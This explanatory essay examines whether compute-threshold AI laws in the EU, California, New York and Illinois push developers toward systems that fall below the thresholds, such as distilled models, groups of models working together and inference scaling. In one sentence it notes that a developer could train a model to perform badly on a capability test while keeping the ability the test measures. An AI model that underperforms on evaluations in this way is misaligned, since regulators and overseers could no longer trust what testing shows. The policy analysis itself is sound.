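# Could Compute-Threshold Rules Push AI Development Toward Less-Scrutinized Architectures?

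## What compute-threshold rules are and whom they cover

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation that lawmakers use to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) models need closer attention. A company that uses more computation than this to train a model takes on safety duties, such as testing the model or publishing a plan for managing its risks. A company that stays below the threshold has lighter duties or none. The European Union adopted a rule of this kind in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own.

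Any compute threshold gives developers a possible reason to build systems that stay below it. For instance, software that lets several smaller models work together might do the job of one large model without any single model crossing the threshold. Whether developers act on that reason is disputed, and the answer depends first on what the laws measure.

### Counting the arithmetic

The models these laws address are networks of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer gives the network a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this trillions of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps in this process, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals.

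The thresholds count total operations (FLOP), which are easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the unit engineers use to rate chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need a little over five weeks to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and about a year to reach the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

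There is a second way to get the number, which needs no knowledge of the hardware:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, D is the number of tokens in the training text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and N is the number of parameters that the model uses on each token. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter when the model trains on one token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the network to find out how to reduce the prediction error, which takes about four more: two to carry the error signal to the layer below and two to work out how the parameter should change. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, chiefly the comparisons that a model makes between tokens in the same passage, which grow with the length of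 the passage. Leaving them out makes little difference for large models and ordinary passages.

For example, DeepSeek-V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any given token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

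Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half of the American one. A model can therefore trigger the heavier duties in Europe without triggering any of the frontier duties in California.

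The total depends heavily on N. If DeepSeek had used all 671 billion parameters for every token of the same text, the total would have been about 6 × 10^25, six times the European threshold. A choice of architecture alone can therefore move a model across a legal threshold, though developers were building sparse models years before any compute threshold existed, because such models are cheaper to train and run.

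Both sums cover only **pretraining**, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Published estimates of training compute usually do the same.

In **reinforcement learning**, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes another six. Heim and Koessler write that fine-tuning, their term for the later stages, usually takes around 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model. Those figures predate the long reinforcement-learning runs used to train later "reasoning" models.

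**Inference compute** is the compute used to run a finished model. Each token the model reads or writes takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what it takes to train on a token. A model that processes three times as many tokens in use as it did in training has therefore used as much compute for inference as for training. Popular models go far beyond that point. Thresholds based on training compute exclude the compute used to serve customers.

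### The enacted rules

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on entering office in 2025. The order told companies to notify the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. It set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, also used the 10^26 figure, but the governor vetoed it.

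According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the American threshold of 10^26 was roughly five times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and no known model exceeded it when the article appeared. It was therefore set for the next generation of models. The European threshold was ten times lower and covered models already on sale, including GPT-4.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | In force |
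| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission; test the model, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and intrusion | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | All covered developers: a transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days. Heavier tier: a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | January 1, 2026 |
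| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; the heavier tier also files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the state's costs | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit for the heavier tier | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

The first amendments to the EU's AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026, and left the compute threshold at 10^25, as the marked-up statute in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement of duties on high-risk uses of AI as the most consequential change. The table's dates for general-purpose models come from Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement*.

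In Europe the number works as a presumption, in both directions. A provider above the line may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission, for its part, may designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Staying under 10^25 is therefore not a guaranteed exit. Nor does it remove every duty, because all providers of general-purpose models must document their training, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. (Openly licensed models get relief from part of this, unless they carry systemic risk.)

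The American state laws give no official a comparable power to designate a particular model, so a foundation model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations isn't covered. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also apply the duties to whoever trains or starts to train the model, so a company that only builds a product on someone else's model isn't a "frontier developer."

Covered developers face additional requirements if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must write and publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly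 Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and asks developers only to explain whether and how they deal with the risks. The law's starting date is January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

New York's law originally differed from California's, but Governor Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought it into line (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines apply only to developers above the revenue line. A company below that line that trains a model with more than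 10^26 operations must still provide a transparency report and incident reports, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

The engrossed bill (the version printed before final passage) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies this structure, including fines that apply only to large developers. Illinois's one substantial addition is a requirement for independent safety audits of frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law that Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 is the first in any state to require them. Large developers have until 2028 to prepare for the audits and the framework. The state disclosure filing and the whistleblower protections are among the parts that start in 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

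South Korea may also belong on the list, but accounts of its rules conflict. Its AI Basic Act and the accompanying decree took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the ministry's notice for the decree set a threshold of 10^26 operations. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes this threshold as one of several conditions that must all be met, including that the system be state of the art. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the final decree dropped the draft's safety provisions. Until this is resolved, it is safer to treat the Korean threshold as announced rather than enacted.

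### Model type as a second condition

These laws cover a model only if it meets the compute threshold and is the kind of model they regulate, so a system that fails either test is not covered.

The European rule applies to a "general-purpose AI model", one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The three state laws apply to a "foundation model", which must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that only predicts how proteins fold. That is twice the American threshold and twenty times the European one, but the company probably has no obligations under any of the four rules, because the model is neither general-purpose nor a foundation model.

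The European definition depends mainly on what a model can do, while the state definitions depend partly on what its developer designed it to do. Under the state definitions, a developer could argue that a model with unexpectedly broad abilities was never "designed for generality". That argument may well fail in court (no reported case has tested it), but it would be harder to make under the European definition.

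Narrow models can still be dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. A system like that falls outside the rules both because it is narrow and because it takes little compute to train.

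### Why legislators chose compute

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute meets these criteria rather well, so they come close to explaining why the legislature chose it. However, the legislature presented them only as criteria for revising the definitions.

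Timing is probably the strongest of the three. A developer chooses N and D before a training run begins, so it can estimate C in advance. European law relies on this by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. California and New York likewise cover a developer once it has begun training a model and intends to pass 10^26. A test of the model's abilities gives less warning because it requires a working model.

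Compute is also easy to measure. The calculation is one line long, whereas a serious test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes specialists and time. Compute use also leaves evidence outside the company. Heim and Koessler point out that firms that rent out computing power could confirm how much a customer used without learning the details of its methods.

Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without naming them. California's lawmakers wrote that they wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They conceded in the same findings that models from such companies might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state might then need further legislation.

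Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute is related to risk. The case for that link rests on scaling laws, the measured pattern that models make fewer prediction errors as training compute grows. Better prediction tends to bring broader abilities, and some of those abilities can do harm. Each of these links is weaker than the one before. Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They want regulators to use it as a first filter, then use closer tests to decide what a developer must do.

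They also argue that a compute rule is hard to dodge, since a developer that cuts compute will usually get a weaker model, which is less of a worry. But this argument holds only "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". It doesn't cover developers that change the architecture or the algorithm, which are the changes at issue here.

### Deliberate avoidance and drift

A capable system can end up below a threshold for two quite different reasons.

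Deliberate avoidance, also called regulatory arbitrage, means changing what one builds, or how one builds it, to stay outside a rule. For example, a company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations might learn from its lawyers what the New York law would require, then cut its training text by a fifth to finish at 8.8 × 10^25.

Drift means that technology moves out of a rule's scope for reasons unrelated to the rule. For example, a second company might find a better way of filtering training text that lets it match last year's model, which took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, with only 8.8 × 10^25. It would adopt the method even where no rule applied, because the method saves money. Heim and Koessler make much the same distinction between gradual gains in efficiency and "active circumvention".

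A regulator with a list of models and their FLOP totals could not tell these two companies apart. They differ in what each would have built without the law, which nobody can observe directly, so the evidence has to be indirect. One source is timing, since a technique that was already spreading before anyone proposed the rule is unlikely to be a response to it. Other sources are an unusual cluster of models just under the threshold and what companies say in documents and testimony.

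The difference matters because the remedies differ. If the main problem is drift, the law is out of date and needs updating. Lawmakers have provided for some of this. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the European threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and California's yearly reviews begin by January 1, 2027. Repealing the threshold would not stop drift, because the technology would change anyway.

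If the main problem is avoidance, the law itself is changing what companies build, possibly for the worse, and companies may just stay below a new threshold too. Lawmakers would then do better to make compliance cheaper, so that fewer companies avoid the duties, or to let officials designate models below the threshold, as the Commission can. Avoidance should also increase with compliance costs, while drift should not depend on them.

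Companies' decisions will often reflect both cost and regulation. A company that already leans towards a smaller model because it is cheaper to run may need only a slight legal incentive to choose it. Its managers could then truthfully give cost as their reason, even though they would have chosen differently without the law.

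## Three answers and the arguments for each

Writers on compute thresholds disagree about whether such rules lead developers to build systems that fall outside them. Some expect thresholds to push developers toward designs that use less training compute, or whose compute the rules don't count. Others think avoiding the rules is not worthwhile, because using less compute usually produces a weaker model. A third group expects capable systems to fall below the thresholds anyway, for technical and commercial reasons, and pays little attention to avoidance.

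Nearly all of these arguments date from 2024 and 2025, before the first American state law took effect in January 2026. They are mostly predictions, and none includes a named example of a developer changing a design because of a threshold.

### Thresholds redirect development

No single author makes this argument from start to finish. Assembled from several, it has three premises and a conclusion:

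1. Training compute is only loosely related to capability and risk, so a dangerous model can use less compute than the threshold.
2. The rules leave out much of what makes a finished system capable, such as the work that several models do together.
3. Developers already want to use less compute, and a threshold gives them one more reason.
4. Developers will therefore put more effort into systems that stay outside the rules, and some of those systems will be as dangerous as the ones inside.

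*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes the fullest case that compute is a poor guide to risk. Better training text can replace a good deal of compute, and so can training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it search documents, use other software or reason at greater length, none of which adds to its training compute. A new architecture could change the relationship between compute and performance again, as earlier ones did for image recognition and language.

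Hooker argues that scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict the next word but are much less reliable for its other abilities. (Writing code is an exception, since it has improved fairly predictably as compute has grown.) So nobody can say which dangerous abilities will appear at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and Hooker found no justification for either number in the policies that use them.

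Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count, while thresholds measure training operations. The essay points out that Aya 23, a language model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But a small model that beats a large one hasn't necessarily used less compute. By the formula C = 6ND, an 8-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as a model 22 times its size if it trains on 22 times as much text. The methods that add capability with few or no extra training operations are better evidence.

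Hooker's other complaint is that the rules don't explain what to count. Suppose a company trains five models separately and averages their answers. The company could report the compute for one model or for all five, and as of July 2024 no regulator had said which was right. It was also unclear how to count compute for a chain of models, each working on the previous one's output, or for agents that call tools or other agents.

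The essay's clearest example of a rule that might change what developers build is the lower threshold in President Biden's executive order, which applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. A developer could keep such data below half of the total and face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Galactica, a science model from 2022, had some ability with biological sequences although they were not its main training data. Its developers finished it before the order was issued, so it shows that the loophole existed but isn't evidence that anyone used it.

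Developers therefore have an opportunity to avoid the rules, but they also need a motive. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, which Dean Ball published in his policy newsletter Hyperdimensional in the spring of 2024, describes one. Some laws use triggers that companies don't want to reduce. The Dodd-Frank Act, for instance, treats American banks differently according to their size. Banks generally want to grow, so a bank that stays small to avoid regulation gives up something it values. Compute, however, is an expense, so developers already want to use as little as they can for any given result, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so.

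Using less compute saves a lot of money even without the law. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, based on a rather optimistic assumption about rental prices. At that rate, a company that cuts a planned run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 8.8 × 10^25 saves about $15 million, plus anything it saves on compliance.

The incentive is real, but its effect is hard to isolate. If developers were going to pursue efficiency anyway, most of their progress would have happened without the threshold, which explains only the rest. Ball calls the threshold "yet another incentive" but doesn't estimate how much it adds.

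Ball returned to the subject in autumn 2024, after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Officials were then considering rules that would make data-centre owners check the identity of customers who rented enough compute to train a very large model. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that publishing a compute threshold would give anyone who wanted to avoid the checks precise instructions for doing so. They could split the training run among several data centres and stay below the limit at each.

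Splitting a training run across data centres can get around a limit on each customer's use of one facility, but it doesn't reduce the model's total compute. A developer that spreads 2 × 10^26 operations over four data centres has the same duties in California as one that uses a single site. Splitting the run might help the developer hide the total from the state, but that would be breaking the law rather than designing around it. Ball didn't expect the leading companies to try, and wasn't sure that training across many sites would ever work well enough.

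The same post has a better example in OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, which reason at length before they answer. Ball thought that SB 1047 probably wouldn't have covered the first two of them, although its drafters had meant to regulate the next generation of frontier models. OpenAI had every commercial reason to build o1, so this too looks like drift. (Ball has since moved on to an alternative. A 2025 paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment is about regulating the company instead of the model.)

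*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, written by Harned for the law firm Fenwick in 2024, describes a way around the rules using distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". A company could train the teacher with more than 10^25 operations and never offer it in the European Union. It could then train a student with fewer than 10^25 operations and sell it there, with only a small loss in performance. Harned warns that this might fail because the AI Act also lets officials classify a model by its capabilities.

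Harned's other main example is the "mixture of agents", in which several language models read one another's draft answers and improve on them. Researchers combined six openly available models this way, each of which had used less than 10^26 operations, and beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, on a test called AlpacaEval 2.0. That test estimates which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, so the result doesn't show that the group could match a larger model at finding software flaws or planning a biological attack.

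*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), by the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, makes the argument most directly. It warns that compute rules may "arbitrarily steer" developers away from transformers, the network design behind most large language models. One alternative is the state space model, which works on a compressed summary of the text instead of on each token individually. Another is Google DeepMind's Griffin, which looks back at only some of the preceding tokens and performed about as well as transformers trained on more than six times as much text. The lawyers accept that there may be good reasons to favour designs that need less compute, such as saving energy. They think lawmakers should pursue such aims openly and not as a side effect of a safety rule.

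They also worry that some developers will keep the transformer but stop training at the threshold. They write that the resulting models could be more error-prone, biased and harmful than they would have been with more training.

Both outcomes are possible, but the examples don't show that either has happened. The Griffin paper, for instance, appeared in February 2024, before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act, and the researchers had the usual reasons to want a cheaper model. The worry about unfinished training also depends on what the developer leaves out. A company that trains on less text gets a model that is worse at most things, including dangerous ones. Cutting the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests would be more troubling, but that stage has usually taken only a small share of the compute, so cutting it would rarely save enough to matter.

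### Escape costs too much

The Cravath lawyers see harm in developers stopping at the threshold, but Heim and Koessler see little to worry about. Their argument, published in its current form in August 2024, is that a developer with a fixed architecture and training method can cut compute only by accepting a weaker model. They think the public loses little when a company avoids the rule this way, because a weaker model is less useful for serious misuse and fewer people will rely on it.

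One argument for compute thresholds is that, as long as the training method stays the same, developers can't game them the way they could game rules based on capability tests. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability that the test is supposed to measure, or could choose favorable tests.

Developers change their methods all the time. Heim and Koessler reply that the resulting efficiency gains are progress, not circumvention. They are probably right about the motive, but that doesn't help a regulator find dangerous models. A model below the threshold that could help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous whether its developer was avoiding the law or saving money.

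Their other reply, which is more relevant to architecture, is that architecture and training algorithm affect capability much less than the amount of compute does. If so, a company that switched to an unfamiliar design to avoid the rules would usually lose more than it gained. They base this on research available by mid-2024 and call that part of their analysis preliminary.

Heim and Koessler similarly doubt that improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, will let small models "leapfrog" models with far more pretraining. They cite estimates that these improvements are equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute. Taken at face value, the top of that range would let a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations perform like an unimproved one trained with 1.8 × 10^27. But developers can improve the larger models too, and some of the methods work better on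 them.

This reply shows that the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold, but not that the models below it are safe. If a model becomes dangerous once it reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, it is dangerous whether or not a better model exists. Heim and Koessler partly acknowledge this when they suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would, to allow for later improvements.

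Their argument about what a threshold is for is stronger. They see it as a first filter that should trigger fairly light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. They criticise Hooker for lacking nuance about this role, though they accept that the essay raises relevant problems. They don't make the point, but if the duties are light, a company also has little reason to redesign a model to stay below the threshold.

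The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Heim and Koessler expect compute to become an even worse proxy for risk if pretraining becomes less important or if something replaces deep learning, but they think the change will be gradual enough for regulators to keep up. They also don't think lowering the threshold is a simple remedy. They cite *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter, which argues that more start-ups and academics can train capable models as methods improve, so lowering the threshold to keep covering such models would place heavy burdens on many of them.

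Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an October 2024 response to the governor's reasons for vetoing SB 1047, also focuses mainly on small companies. Critics of thresholds want regulators to measure dangerous capabilities directly. The article argues that without a threshold, this would mean testing every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no serious risk. The largest companies could afford that, but many start-ups couldn't. A threshold that rises over time would limit the testing to a few large developers, and regulators could raise it again if the first models above it turned out to be harmless.

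Transformer also considers two ways models might escape the rule. One is to hide a large training run by spreading it over many sites. The article finds this implausible because a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to risk being caught lying to the government about it. This is a fair answer to concealment, but it doesn't apply to a company that openly builds a kind of system the rule doesn't cover.

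The other is the reasoning model, such as o1, which may be more capable than its training compute suggests. The article proposes that regulators count the compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference. Alternatively, they could cover any model whose capabilities are similar to those of models above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did. The author admits that this last idea is "a bit of a fudge". It also brings back some of the testing that the threshold was supposed to avoid, since someone has to test a small model to find out whether it matches a large one.

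### Drift matters more than avoidance

People who hold the remaining position accept much of Hooker's evidence but explain it differently. They argue that developers adopted new methods because they improve models, and that training compute totals measure those improvements badly or not at all. On this view, the thresholds are becoming a worse guide to capability, and would be even if the laws had no influence on developers.

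The research group Epoch AI set out this view in the second half of 2025 in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. (Google DeepMind trains frontier models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them.) The article describes what has changed since the EU drafted the AI Act, when pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute and more pretraining reliably produced a better model.

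First, some operations improve a model far more than others. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% and its reasoning model o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH test, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and spent less than 10% of the original pretraining compute on the extra training. The same amount of additional pretraining would have made almost no difference, but a law that adds up operations treats the two uses as equal.

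Second, developers use a lot of compute on work that the usual total leaves out. To distil a model, they train a teacher and run it to produce material for the student, but most policies count only the student's training. They may also use one model to write training text for another. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The AI Act counts the generation of such text, while President Biden's order did not. Developers also train reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and Epoch found that the rules don't account for these either.

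Finally, good software around a model can make it more capable. Epoch's example is Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude models much stronger programming assistants by giving them tools and access to files. This gain comes from the product's design and adds nothing to the training compute total.

Each change has an ordinary commercial explanation. Small distilled models are faster and cheaper to run, reasoning training raises performance, and customers want an assistant that can edit their code. Epoch doesn't list avoiding regulation among the motives. Avoidance may still play a part, but the popularity of these methods is not in itself evidence of it.

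Epoch notes in a footnote that if developers were only getting better at pretraining, lawmakers could lower the threshold from time to time and keep catching models of about the same capability. It is much harder to correct for several new methods that interact in ways nobody yet understands, because no single threshold will be right for all of them. Epoch still doesn't recommend abandoning compute, because regulators can estimate it before training and check it afterwards, and Epoch expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most compute.

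The philosopher Toby Ord concentrates on one kind of drift, the growing use of inference compute. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published in February of that year, offers a rule of thumb for comparing compute spent on an answer with compute spent on pretraining:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

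If a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times as much compute on each answer, an increase of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model should therefore perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations. Its training compute would be well below both the European and American thresholds, but it would have the abilities of a model above both. Ord wrote that this "threatens to break" the whole approach.

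Ord's rule of thumb also implies that inference would be an expensive way to avoid the law. To make a model trained with 10^25 operations perform like one trained with 10^26, a developer would need about 27 times as much compute for every answer. A company with hundreds of millions of users would need that extra compute each time someone used the model, just to escape a duty it could meet once per model. It might still choose long reasoning because its customers want better answers, but probably not to avoid the duty.

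Someone who needs only a few answers can afford far more inference compute for each one. Ord points out that a user could multiply inference compute by 100,000 for a small number of important tasks, which may be all that a person planning an attack would need. Many methods of using extra compute stop helping after a certain point, but Ord thought developers were quickly raising that point.

By October 2025, Ord had softened the conclusion. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025) repeats the example but says that inference scaling "complicates" the use of thresholds and doesn't necessarily mean giving them up. The reasons resemble Heim and Koessler's. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from longer reasoning, and the most capable systems will probably still be among them. The remaining worry is that thresholds will miss some dangerous models, a much smaller concern than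 the collapse of the method.

Epoch AI and Ord differ about reinforcement learning. Epoch reports very high returns from the small amount used for o1. Ord cites xAI's Grok 4, which used about 10^26 operations after pretraining and doesn't seem to have improved much, though he calls this evidence inconclusive. Both could be right if reinforcement learning has diminishing returns. Where a rule counts this stage, the amount developers need affects whether the rule covers them. Strong reasoning models can stay below the threshold if a small amount is enough, but reinforcement learning alone will take them to 10^26 operations if developers need as much as xAI used.

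### A forecast of too many models

These arguments are about capable systems that the rules miss. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from April of that year, raise the opposite problem. They estimated that about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations at that time, and that two had used more than 10^26. By the end of 2028 they expected between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold, with a median of 165. For the 10^26 threshold they expected between 45 and 148, with a median of 81. (Both ranges are 90% intervals.)

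The forecast assumes that the total computing power used for AI will grow about fourfold each year. It allocates 40% of that power to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. It then divides this share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as developers did from 2017 to 2023. Because training runs grow across the whole range while the legal threshold stays fixed, the number of new models above the threshold rises each year. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would catch a steadier number, around 14 to 16 new models a year.

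Ball anticipated this difficulty in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. If lawmakers leave a threshold alone, falling prices will subject much of the industry to the rules. If they raise it to follow the largest models, smaller developers will soon reach the same capability while staying below it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised the first of these problems in October, when he objected that a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns lawmakers against drawing the line either too broadly or too narrowly.

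A rule can be too broad and too narrow at the same time. Suppose that by 2028 it takes a fifth as much compute to reach a given capability. Some models above 10^25 operations will then be unremarkable, while some below it will match the models that worried legislators in 2024. So a rise in the number of covered models is not evidence that the threshold still tracks risk.

The forecast also doesn't show that developers won't avoid the rules, because it extends past trends and leaves out any response to the law. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the rules could make releasing models above the thresholds less attractive, in which case their numbers would be too high. Later researchers can compare the forecast with actual releases. A general shortfall would be weak evidence of avoidance, since slower spending or better methods would also produce one. Fewer models than forecast just above 10^26,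 together with more than forecast just below it, would be harder to explain without the law.

### Where the answers part

The disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

Much of the case for redirection assumes that a company can report less compute by dividing the work among several models or moving it to a later stage. Hooker found no guidance in 2024 on how to count compute in these cases. If regulators add it all together, many of the proposed ways to stay under the threshold would not work.

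Heim and Koessler can accept that models trained below the compute threshold will become more capable, provided that this happens slowly enough for regulators to adjust. Their case is much weaker if a developer can train a seriously dangerous model with a small fraction of the threshold compute before anyone revises the law.

**Can other architectures replace a large training run?** For a company to sell a group of small models as a replacement for a large one, the group would need to work across many tasks at a tolerable price. Winning on one test, as in Harned's example, isn't enough. Narrower systems could still matter for safety if the one thing they do well is dangerous.

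**How do firms respond to thresholds?** The answer separates redirection from drift. If either is right, capable systems will appear below the threshold, but redirection also requires someone to have chosen a design they would otherwise have rejected.

**Is the result harder to oversee?** Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn fear that developers will stop early and release worse models, while Heim and Koessler expect the models that use less compute to be safer. Neither pair examines whether the alternatives would be easier or harder for an outsider to inspect than a large language model. A company might avoid a threshold by building a system whose steps are easy to read and check, or by spreading the work over so many parts that nobody is responsible for testing the whole.

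## What the laws count when a system is not one large model

A company can get under a compute threshold by dividing the work among several models only if regulators don't add up the compute used for all of them. Hooker found no guidance on this in July 2024. A year later, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provided a good deal of it. California has a much shorter rule, which is in the statute.

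The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's duties on general-purpose models, and it says it will base its enforcement on this reading.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act had little to do with counting compute. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, describes them as a response to problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. As of October, the Commission hadn't asked the standards bodies for a standard on general-purpose models, so the guidelines remain the most detailed official account of what to count.

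### The lower European line

The AI Act's lighter duties still apply to every general-purpose model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission's indicator that a model is general-purpose is that it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language (as text, including code, or as speech), or images or video from text.

The 10^23 figure is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission's consultation draft had proposed 10^22 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its example models below 10^23 were unrepresentative, because academics and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

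Most proposed alternatives to a single large model would still be above this line. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, used 33 times as much compute. If a company replaced one large model with ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, all ten would count as general-purpose models, and the company would have the lighter duties for each of them. It would avoid safety testing and incident reports, the duties that matter most here.

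The guidelines allow for the indicator being wrong in both directions. A model that takes 10^24 operations to train but only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even though it produces text. Neither is one that only plays chess or predicts the weather. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it does a wide range of tasks well.

### What enters the European total

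Developers count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters toward the 10^23 threshold, but they count much more toward the 10^25 threshold. For the higher threshold, the AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and its recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law) extend this to activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including generating synthetic data. The European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Compute that customers use after release does not count.

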